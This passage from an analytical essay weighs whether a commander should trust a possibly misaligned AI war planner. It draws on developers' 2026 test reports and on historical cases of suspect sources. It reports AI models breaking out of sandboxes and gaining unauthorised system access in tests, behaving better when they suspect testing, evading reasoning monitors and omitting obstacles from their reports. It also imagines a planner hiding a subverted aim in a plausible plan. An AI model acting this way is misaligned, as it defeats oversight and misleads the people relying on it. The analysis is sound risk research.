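| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Training probably changed how the newer models behave in the sandbox, rather than only teaching them to recognise tests. Opus 5.5 broke out far less often than Mythos 5.1, although its awareness score was only one point higher. But the awareness scores come from different transcripts, and cheema points out that Anthropic has hardly estimated how far awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it would behave in a war.

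Anthropic's overall risk rating nevertheless got worse. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that the company had assessed Fable 5, the more restricted form of Mythos 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". (A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.) In November, after Mythos 5.2 had done much better in the sandbox, the rating was "low", one step worse. Such a rating has to account for what a model could do as well as what it is inclined to do, and by then Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The "low" rating is therefore not a value of m.

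Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to m. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models it covers, and tests of those models. Anthropic takes each argument to support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they may justify "very unlikely", but all four are Anthropic's arguments about its own models, so a mistake in one may recur in the others. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this is not an independent check on whether Claude can be trusted.

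The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. OpenAI has a similar problem. According to the system card for its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI explained that the earlier Astra's evasion results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, so they show ability rather than inclination. A September revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

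AI systems are also getting better at acting without help. In December, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. No security team was watching the network. AISI had asked the models to break in, so the result is not evidence of bad aims. The 1,200 agents left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, which suggests that systems in mid-2026 were poor at hiding, but the December result makes that less reassuring. A more capable system with hidden objectives might leave much less evidence, so the commander could see fewer incidents while the danger grew.

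### From this evidence to a range for m

These tests measure how often a model does something in a given situation, while m is a credence about what kind of planner the commander has, so she has to use judgement to get from the test rates to m. A range of 1 to 20 percent seems defensible for severe misalignment, the kind that could lose her 400 points. Going much below 1 percent would mean relying on tests that come with warnings against reading too much into them. Going far above 20 percent would need better evidence of lasting aims than the incidents provide. If she counted every tendency to game a task as misalignment, m could be much higher, but the average loss would be lower.

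If s is 0.5, a range of 1 to 20 percent for m gives a range of 0.5 to 10 percent for p, the credence that the plan is subverted. The threshold of 9 percent lies near the top of that range, and she reaches it when m is about 18 percent:

| m | p when s is 0.5 | Value of executing if L is 400 | Value of executing if L is 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | +37.8 | +19.8 |
| 5% | 2.5% | +29 | −61 |
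| 10% | 5% | +18 | −162 |
| 20% | 10% | −4 | −364 |

With a possible loss of 400, she should execute the plan for nearly every value of m in the range. Executing when m is 20 percent is worse than refusing by only 4 points on average, while refusing when m is 1 percent gives up almost 38. More research on m would help her little with this decision.

With a possible loss of 4,000, the break-even value of m falls to about 2 percent. She should then refuse, because current evidence can't justify an estimate of m close to the bottom of the range. The uncertainty matters most in intermediate cases. If the loss is 400 but the opportunity is so good that s is 1, the break-even value of m is about 9 percent, close to the middle of the range, so two reasonable officers could read the same system cards and choose differently.

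### OpenAI's decision to hold back a model

Developers also have to act without knowing whether their systems are misaligned. In late September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards.

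OpenAI could have refused the update without thinking the risk was high. It already had GPT-6 Astra, so by refusing it gave up only the difference between two similar models for a while. If that difference was worth 5 points and a disaster would have lost 400, refusing was the better choice whenever the chance of disaster was above about 1.2 percent. A company could therefore reasonably hold back a model that was 98 percent likely to cause no disaster.

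OpenAI also made use of the delay after it withheld GPT-6.1, briefly pausing training of its most capable systems and resuming after it had cut off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after withholding GPT-6.1. According to the new system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Because the card's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, the delay may still have achieved a good deal. But the release does not prove that OpenAI solved the problem, especially since, as Bloomberg notes, the company's main rival was days away from going public.

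### Anthropic's change to its pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The threshold rule gives a reason for this, because a pause is worth less if a rival will go ahead anyway. As in Tan's model of a race, this argument is strongest when a disaster would hurt everyone no matter who caused it. It is weaker if one leading company's pause would lead others to pause too, because a company that announces in advance that it won't pause in a close race gives its rivals less reason to stop.

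A developer may also accept more risk than is right for everyone affected, because it keeps much of the gain and bears only part of the loss. Suppose a release without a disaster gains the company 40 points, and a disaster does 400 points of harm to the world, including 40 to the company. The company would expect to benefit from a release if the chance of disaster were below 50 percent. For the world as a whole, counting the same gain, the chance would have to be below about 9 percent. Anthropic's change is therefore good evidence that it thinks it would lose ground to rivals by pausing, but poor evidence that the risk of misalignment is small.

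### Where the likeness to command ends

A developer that releases a model can still restrict it, monitor it or withdraw it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required safeguards against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Such measures work mainly by lowering s, because they give a misaligned model fewer chances to do harm, whatever its aims. They protect the commander much less. A sandbox can stop an AI planner from sending harmful commands over a network, but it can't stop the commander's own officers from carrying out a harmful plan she has accepted.

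She also can't retrain the planner in two days, and she has no older march nearly as good to fall back on. In other respects her position is better than the developer's. She has to judge only one plan, rather than millions of uses by strangers, and her own army suffers if it goes wrong, so she has no reason to discount the loss.

If she uses a released model, its makers have judged it safe, but only for ordinary uses, with safeguards in place and with their own gains and losses in mind. They based that judgment on the same tests that the system card describes, so if she has already lowered m because of those tests, she shouldn't lower it again because they released the model.

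## Four historical decisions made under suspicion

No public record describes a commander using a superhuman AI's plan in battle, but commanders and intelligence officers have often had to decide whether to trust a source that might be mistaken or working for the enemy. At Midway in 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz relied on a source that proved sound. German commanders in 1944 believed Garbo, who was a British double agent. From 1964 some CIA officers rejected the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko, although he was probably genuine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack.

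### Midway, 1942

In the spring of 1942 the Japanese navy was preparing to attack a place that its radio messages called AF. American codebreakers in the Pacific had concluded in March that AF was Midway, a small island base northwest of Hawaii. According to Parker's *Priceless Advantage*, Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, reported that they intercepted only 60 percent of possible messages and decoded 40 percent of those, or about a quarter of the traffic. He had no other source. Some analysts in Washington thought AF was Samoa, Hawaii or the West Coast, and on May 15 a message from Washington predicted an offensive against Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji. But by the next day Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, almost entirely agreed with Nimitz. Most of the remaining doubters were staff officers and commanders of other forces.

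The Japanese had ten aircraft carriers to the Americans' three. If the codebreakers were right, Nimitz could surprise part of a much stronger fleet, but if they were wrong, his carriers would be in the wrong place or in a trap. *What WAS Nimitz Thinking?* (Parshall, 2022) reports that Nimitz was willing to fight as many as five enemy carriers with two of his own if the damaged *Yorktown* was not repaired in time.

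Nimitz's main alternative was to keep the carriers back to defend Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. General Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, preferred this and told Nimitz to plan for what the Japanese were able to do rather than what their messages suggested they would do. That is close to the worst-case rule of setting s to 1. Nimitz took the objection seriously enough to have one of his captains, James Steele, argue against the codebreakers at every opportunity, but Steele never gave him enough reason to change his mind.

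The codebreakers then devised a simple test. They used an undersea cable that the Japanese could not tap to tell the garrison on Midway to complain by ordinary radio that it was short of fresh water. On May 22 the codebreaking station in Melbourne circulated an intercepted Japanese message saying that AF had only enough water for two weeks. The Melbourne analysts asked Hawaii to check whether the complaint was authentic, so they apparently did not know it was staged.

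Parker first wrote that no direct evidence of this episode existed. Donald Showers, a retired admiral, then told him in a letter that he had been sitting at the next desk when the codebreaker Jasper Holmes proposed the idea. Parker printed Showers's account in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*. Showers and Holmes differed on who contributed and at which desks, but they agreed on the main facts.

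The test is the most famous part of the story, but writers disagree about how much depended on it. The NSA, the American agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications, writes that Nimitz could not commit his forces "on a hunch". Pruitt, writing for the History Channel's website, describes the test as a way to dispel the doubts in Washington. The dates fit her account better. Nimitz ordered two of his carriers back to Hawaii on May 16 and told all three to hurry on May 18, before he had the result. But he didn't send the first carriers to Midway until May 28, so he could still have changed his mind if the test had failed. The test didn't delay him, because the carriers needed those days to sail home.

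### What the water test could not settle

Nimitz worried that the codebreakers might have misread AF, and also that the Japanese might be sending false messages to mislead him. He wrote on May 16 that he had a fairly good idea of the enemy's intentions "unless the enemy is using radio deception on a grand scale". The water test was an excellent check on the codebreakers' reading, since Tokyo would hardly have reported a water shortage at AF if AF had been Samoa. But it was nearly useless for detecting deception, because an enemy who wanted Nimitz to believe that AF was Midway would have been glad to repeat the story about the water. The Japanese report was about as likely under a deliberate deception as under a real plan.

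Rear Admiral Robert Theobald commanded the force defending Alaska. Nimitz, who relied on the codebreakers, sent him their account of the Japanese plan for the Aleutian Islands, but Theobald rejected it twice because he suspected a trick to draw him westward. He stationed his main force 400 miles south of his base at Kodiak, and in June the Japanese took the islands of Attu and Kiska without having to fight that force.

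His fear was reasonable, because the Americans were using a similar deception themselves. A seaplane tender and a cruiser steamed around the Coral Sea imitating carriers' radio traffic, and Japanese analysts told their commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, that an American carrier force was still there. But inventing months of consistent traffic for an operation involving more than 200 ships is much harder than using two ships to imitate one task force. Nimitz therefore had good reason, independent of the water test, to think deception on that scale improbable.

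He also had a good fallback. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), his carriers waited at a place code-named Point Luck, from which they could also have protected Pearl Harbor if the forecast was mistaken. His orders also let his admirals decline the battle after they had seen what was coming. The defence website 19FortyFive quotes his instruction to avoid exposing the carriers to a superior force without a good prospect of doing greater damage to the enemy. Rubel (2015), in *Deconstructing Nimitz's Principle of Calculated Risk*, defines a calculated risk as one a commander accepts after analysing the odds, the potential losses and the consequences of failure.

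Nimitz would have learned little by waiting longer. On May 27 the Japanese changed their cipher, and the codebreakers could then read almost no new messages. They could still learn something from where transmissions came from and who sent them, but the carriers had to leave or miss the battle.

The Japanese lost four carriers. The U.S. Pacific Fleet reported losing the *Yorktown*, a destroyer, about 150 planes and 307 men. The American intelligence was sound, but it had missed a vital fact, that Yamamoto himself was following some 700 miles west of Midway with a powerful force of battleships. He intended to destroy the American fleet once it came out to fight. The codebreakers in Melbourne had concluded that he would not take direct command at sea, and nobody detected his force before the battle.

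### Garbo, 1944

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo, convinced German intelligence that he ran a network of spies in Britain. In fact he worked for MI5, the British security service, and the spies were imaginary. Like the enemy in Sobel's model, he gave accurate information until he had an important lie to tell.

After the Allies landed in Normandy on June 6, 1944, the German command had to decide whether to send its troops near Calais, further up the coast, to Normandy or keep them in place for a second, larger landing. According to Thames & Hudson's *Garbo*, it ordered strong reserves to Normandy on June 8. The next day Garbo falsely reported that Normandy was a diversion. According to the BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler*, he supported this by claiming that 75 divisions had been massed in England before the landings, implying that many more were still to come. His German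 contact passed the message to the high command, which kept troops near Calais.

This probably looked like the cautious choice to the Germans, because they could still send the troops to Normandy a week later but could not easily pull them out of the fighting there to meet a landing at Calais. The deception worked by making this flexibility look valuable. But the Allies landed more men every day, so the troops became less useful the longer the Germans held them back.

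### What Garbo's accurate reports were worth

Garbo had protected his reputation by warning the Germans of the Normandy landings just before they began. The British timed the warning to be accurate but too late to be of military use. An officer who counted how often Garbo was right would have trusted him more after the warning, but one who asked how much the report had hurt the British might have trusted him less.

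Suppose such an officer thought there was a 20 percent chance that the British controlled Garbo. If a real spy who learned of the landings could have got a useful warning out half the time, and a controlled one would always be late, the late warning should have raised the officer's estimate to 33 percent. But County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* reports that Garbo's German handlers were not listening when he sent the message. They could blame themselves for some of the delay, which made his timing weaker evidence against him.

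The Germans also had little chance of checking Garbo's reports independently. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, their two other most important agents in Britain, Brutus and Tate, worked for MI5 too. Agreement among the three was therefore hardly better evidence than Garbo's word alone. The same is true of agreement among AI planners that share a fault.

The British were much better able to check whether their deception had worked. According to Google Arts & Culture, the Allies intercepted and deciphered a message showing that the Germans had accepted it. A misaligned planner would have the same advantage if it could see which of its claims persuaded the staff.

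It is less clear how much Garbo changed. MI5's *Agent GARBO* credits him with a significant contribution to the success of D-Day, but MI5 is assessing its own agent. Parra's *Fortitude, GARBO et le rempart de mensonges* points out that Calais was the most likely place for a landing because it was closest to Britain. The Germans therefore already had good reason to expect an attack there, and might have kept many of the troops in place without him. This is a reason to worry about ordinary-looking plans as well as baffling ones, because a misaligned planner that knew what the staff already feared could hide its purpose in a plan they found sensible.

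The Local reports that the Germans never discovered the deception, even when the second landing did not come, and that they awarded him the Iron Cross. They could blame a change in Allied plans, much as a commander could blame bad luck when a subverted plan fails.

### Nosenko, from 1964

Yuri Nosenko, an officer in the KGB, the Soviet security service, defected to the United States early in 1964. He claimed to know that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed President Kennedy a few months before. The Washington Times (2023) recounts that James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, and several colleagues thought Moscow had sent Nosenko to mislead them about Oswald. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, encouraged this view with his theory of a vast Soviet deception plan.

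The fear was reasonable at first. Moscow had a strong motive to clear itself of the assassination, and Nosenko's story and its timing were both convenient. The CIA stood to gain a well-placed source on the KGB if he was genuine, but a plant might give the president false assurances about his predecessor's murder. Some officers also suspected that Nosenko was protecting a Soviet spy, or *mole*, inside the CIA.

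The CIA confined Yuri Nosenko for more than three years and questioned him harshly, but its officers still disagreed about whether he was a genuine defector. He had contradicted himself and exaggerated his rank, as a plant might, but a genuine defector who wanted to seem important might have done the same. The contradictions were therefore weaker evidence that he was a plant than they seemed.

An officer who suspects that a defector is a plant can also explain away evidence in the defector's favour. If a report proves false, the defector is a liar, and if it proves true, Moscow supplied it as bait. Either explanation may be right, but the two outcomes can't both justify more suspicion. Suppose the officer thinks the defector is 50 percent likely to be a plant and that the next report is as likely to prove true as false. If a true report would raise his estimate to 60 percent, a false one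 has to lower it to 40. If both outcomes justified more suspicion, he could raise his estimate before checking the report, because he already knows that it will prove either true or false.

An internal CIA study, *Impact of the "Monster Plot" on CIA's Positive Intelligence and CI Missions*, describes the wider damage. Critics used the name "Monster Plot" for the theory that Angleton and his allies believed. Suspicion held up the search for new sources during the 1960s and cast doubt on existing ones. If a source was thought to be tainted, officers distrusted even information they could have confirmed. The study could not examine in depth how many new sources the agency had lost, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

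The CIA was least justified in distrusting information it could confirm. Nosenko told the agency about microphones that the KGB had hidden in the American embassy in Moscow, and people could search the walls for them whatever his loyalties were. His loyalty mattered far more for his claims about Oswald, since nobody could search the KGB's files. The CIA could have accepted the first kind of claim and withheld judgement on the second. This resembles carrying out only the parts of a plan that the staff can verify, though it suits a defector's many separate reports better than a single march.

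### The case that Nosenko was a plant

The CIA eventually accepted Nosenko as genuine, but Tennent Bagley, one of the CIA officers who had dealt with him, argued for decades that he was a plant, most fully in his book *Spy Wars*. The journalist Jefferson Morley, who interviewed Bagley, rejects this because nobody has identified a plausible mole for Nosenko to have been protecting, and because CIA operations did not suffer the damage that such a mole would have caused. Morley's passage appears in a forum thread by Graves, *The Chapter Titled "Sinister Implications" from Mark Riebling's Book "Wedge"*.

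Neither reason is conclusive. The CIA might have failed to identify a mole and mistaken the damage he did for bad luck, just as Benabou and Laroque's investors might mistake a dishonest adviser's bad advice for bad luck. Morley's reasons also apply only to the theory that Nosenko was protecting a mole, and Moscow could have sent him only to clear itself of the assassination. Still, fifty years without a plausible suspect makes the larger conspiracy less likely, and the simplest account is that Nosenko was a genuine defector who told some lies.

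If Bagley was right, Angleton correctly rejected a false source, but his suspicion of other sources would still have done serious harm. One planted defector is a poor reason to treat every defector as a plant. Similarly, one subverted plan from one AI system would not prove that every system was misaligned, unless the same cause affected them all.

### Petrov, September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Petrov had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. No missiles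 arrived. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He did not trust the system, which was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also thought it odd that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles when the other side could answer with hundreds.

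His reasoning about the number of missiles is a good use of a likelihood ratio. Suppose he first put the chance of a real attack at 50 percent. If one real attack in fifty would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the small number multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 25. The chance of an attack falls to about 4 percent. This result depends on his assumption about how the Americans would attack. If they had planned to destroy the Soviet leadership with a handful of missiles first, the small number would have been a reason for alarm.

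Petrov later described his decision as at best a fifty-fifty guess, but it could still have been right. If the attack was real, a warning might have let Soviet leaders launch before they lost their missiles, but it couldn't have saved their cities. Suppose a true warning was worth 10 points to them, and a false one had a one in twenty chance of causing a war that would lose them 1,000. Then G is 10 and L is 50, so he should have passed the warning on as real only if the chance of a false alarm was below 10/60, or about 17 percent. At 50 percent, he should have rejected it.

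Refusal was also easier to correct than action. If missiles had been on their way, radar would have detected them some minutes later, while the leaders still had a little time to respond. No one could have recalled Soviet missiles launched in response to a false alarm. Waiting alone would resolve Petrov's doubt, but it would not resolve a commander's doubt about her planner's loyalty.

He could not launch anything, and his superiors might well have dismissed a warning of five missiles too. His report removed one opportunity for a fatal mistake, but nobody knows how close the Soviet Union came to making it.

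### The four decisions compared

None of these decision makers is known to have written down a numerical credence, gain or loss, so the stakes in the table are reconstructed from what they knew and what they could have done instead.

| | Midway | Garbo | Nosenko | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Nimitz relied on a sound source | German commanders relied on a false one | Angleton and others rejected a source that was probably sound | Petrov rejected a false one |
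| What they knew | About a quarter of the radio traffic | An agent with an accurate record backed what they already expected | A defector told some truths and some lies at a convenient time | A new system reported five missiles and no radar confirmed them |
| Main alternative | Hold the carriers back for Oahu | Send the reserves to Normandy | Use the claims that officers could check | Report a real attack |
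| Gain from relying on the source if it was sound | Surprise against a stronger fleet | A strong defence at Calais | A well-placed source on the KGB | Time to launch before the missiles landed |
| Loss from relying on it if it was false | The carriers, or Hawaii | The battle in Normandy | False assurances about Oswald, perhaps a protected mole | Nuclear war by mistake |
| What they could reverse | Almost everything until the fleets met | The order to wait, but it cost more each day | Most of it, though officers lost years | A report, perhaps; a launch, never |
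| What delay cost | The chance to reach Midway in time | A stronger Allied foothold | New sources and three years of a man's life | Minutes of warning |
| What they could test | The meaning of AF, but hardly deception | Little that MI5 did not control | Individual reports | The launches, by radar, within minutes |

Nimitz and the German high command both chose a position that would still be useful if their source was wrong. Point Luck covered Pearl Harbor as well as Midway, and the reserves at Calais could still march to Normandy. But these fallbacks lost their value at different rates. Nimitz would have known within days whether the Japanese were coming to Midway. The Germans had no date by which the second landing had to come, so they could keep waiting for it while their position in Normandy got worse.

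A commander who keeps two divisions in reserve because her AI planner predicts a second attack should therefore set a date in advance for when she will stop expecting it. If the planner may be misaligned, she should not let it choose the date.

### Reports, plans and people

All four cases are about information, which makes them easier than the case of the unverifiable plan. Nimitz's codebreakers told him where the Japanese were going, but his own staff planned where to put the carriers. Because the staff understood their plan, they could design it to limit the damage if the codebreakers were wrong. A commander who receives a complete plan she doesn't understand can't easily do this, because she doesn't know which parts depend on which claims. Moving one division to a safer place may ruin a plan that was made in good faith, and may not protect her if the plan was subverted.

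She could reduce this difficulty by asking the planner for information instead of a plan. If it reported that the enemy had left a valley empty, her officers could send a patrol to check and build their own plan around the answer. They would probably lose some of the advantage of a planner that thinks better than they do.

Only two of the four sources could have been disloyal, because the codebreakers and the satellites had no aims of their own. An enemy could still try to feed either one false signals. Garbo is the closest parallel to a misaligned planner, because he knew what his readers believed and chose what to tell them. Even he had to work with events he could not control, such as a handler who was not listening.

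The people involved could also question each other usefully. Nimitz worked with his intelligence officer every day and could watch him answer Steele's objections. A commander can question an AI planner too, but she can't judge its sincerity from a shared career, and it may be able to answer every objection convincingly without difficulty. Even among humans, questioning doesn't always settle doubts, since three years of questioning Nosenko did not produce agreement about him.

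An AI planner is easier to examine than Nosenko was in one respect. The CIA had only one Nosenko, and he remembered every earlier interrogation. A developer can run many copies of a model, give each a different version of the same question and compare the answers, as the investigators in AuditBench did. This would help the commander only if someone had done it before her crisis.

### Hindsight and the choice of famous cases

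Two of the four sources turned out to be false because this section uses one case for each combination of decision and outcome, so the split doesn't show how often suspect sources are false. Estimating p from history would require a list of all the occasions on which a commander relied on a doubtful source, including the unremarkable ones, and nobody has such a list.

Famous cases are also unusual in how they ended. If Nimitz's source had a one-in-five chance of being false, he would still have found the Japanese where he expected four times out of five, and historians would praise his judgement in much the same words each of those times. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* cites a warning from the researcher Ben Connable that military thinking rests on a few events, which may be unrepresentative or inaccurately told. It also asks whether the Japanese at Midway were really superior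 to the Americans, as most accounts have assumed. If they weren't, Nimitz took a smaller risk than he thought, and his victory is weaker evidence for boldness.

The battle was an imperfect test of Nimitz's trust in the codebreakers. He later called it "essentially a victory of intelligence", but Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* agrees only "up to a point". The intelligence put his carriers in the right place, but they still had to find and hit the enemy, so he could have been right to trust the codebreakers and still lost the battle.

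Theobald, by contrast, looks foolish because the intelligence was sound, yet he was right that navies practise deception by radio. A fair judgement of him depends on how probable deception was, given what he knew in May 1942, and whether his position would have protected Alaska if the intelligence had been a deception. An internal CIA review of the Nosenko case says that "no post hoc investigation can ever capture the perspective" of the people who had to act. The review was originally going to omit the officers' names because it seemed unfair to judge them with hindsight.
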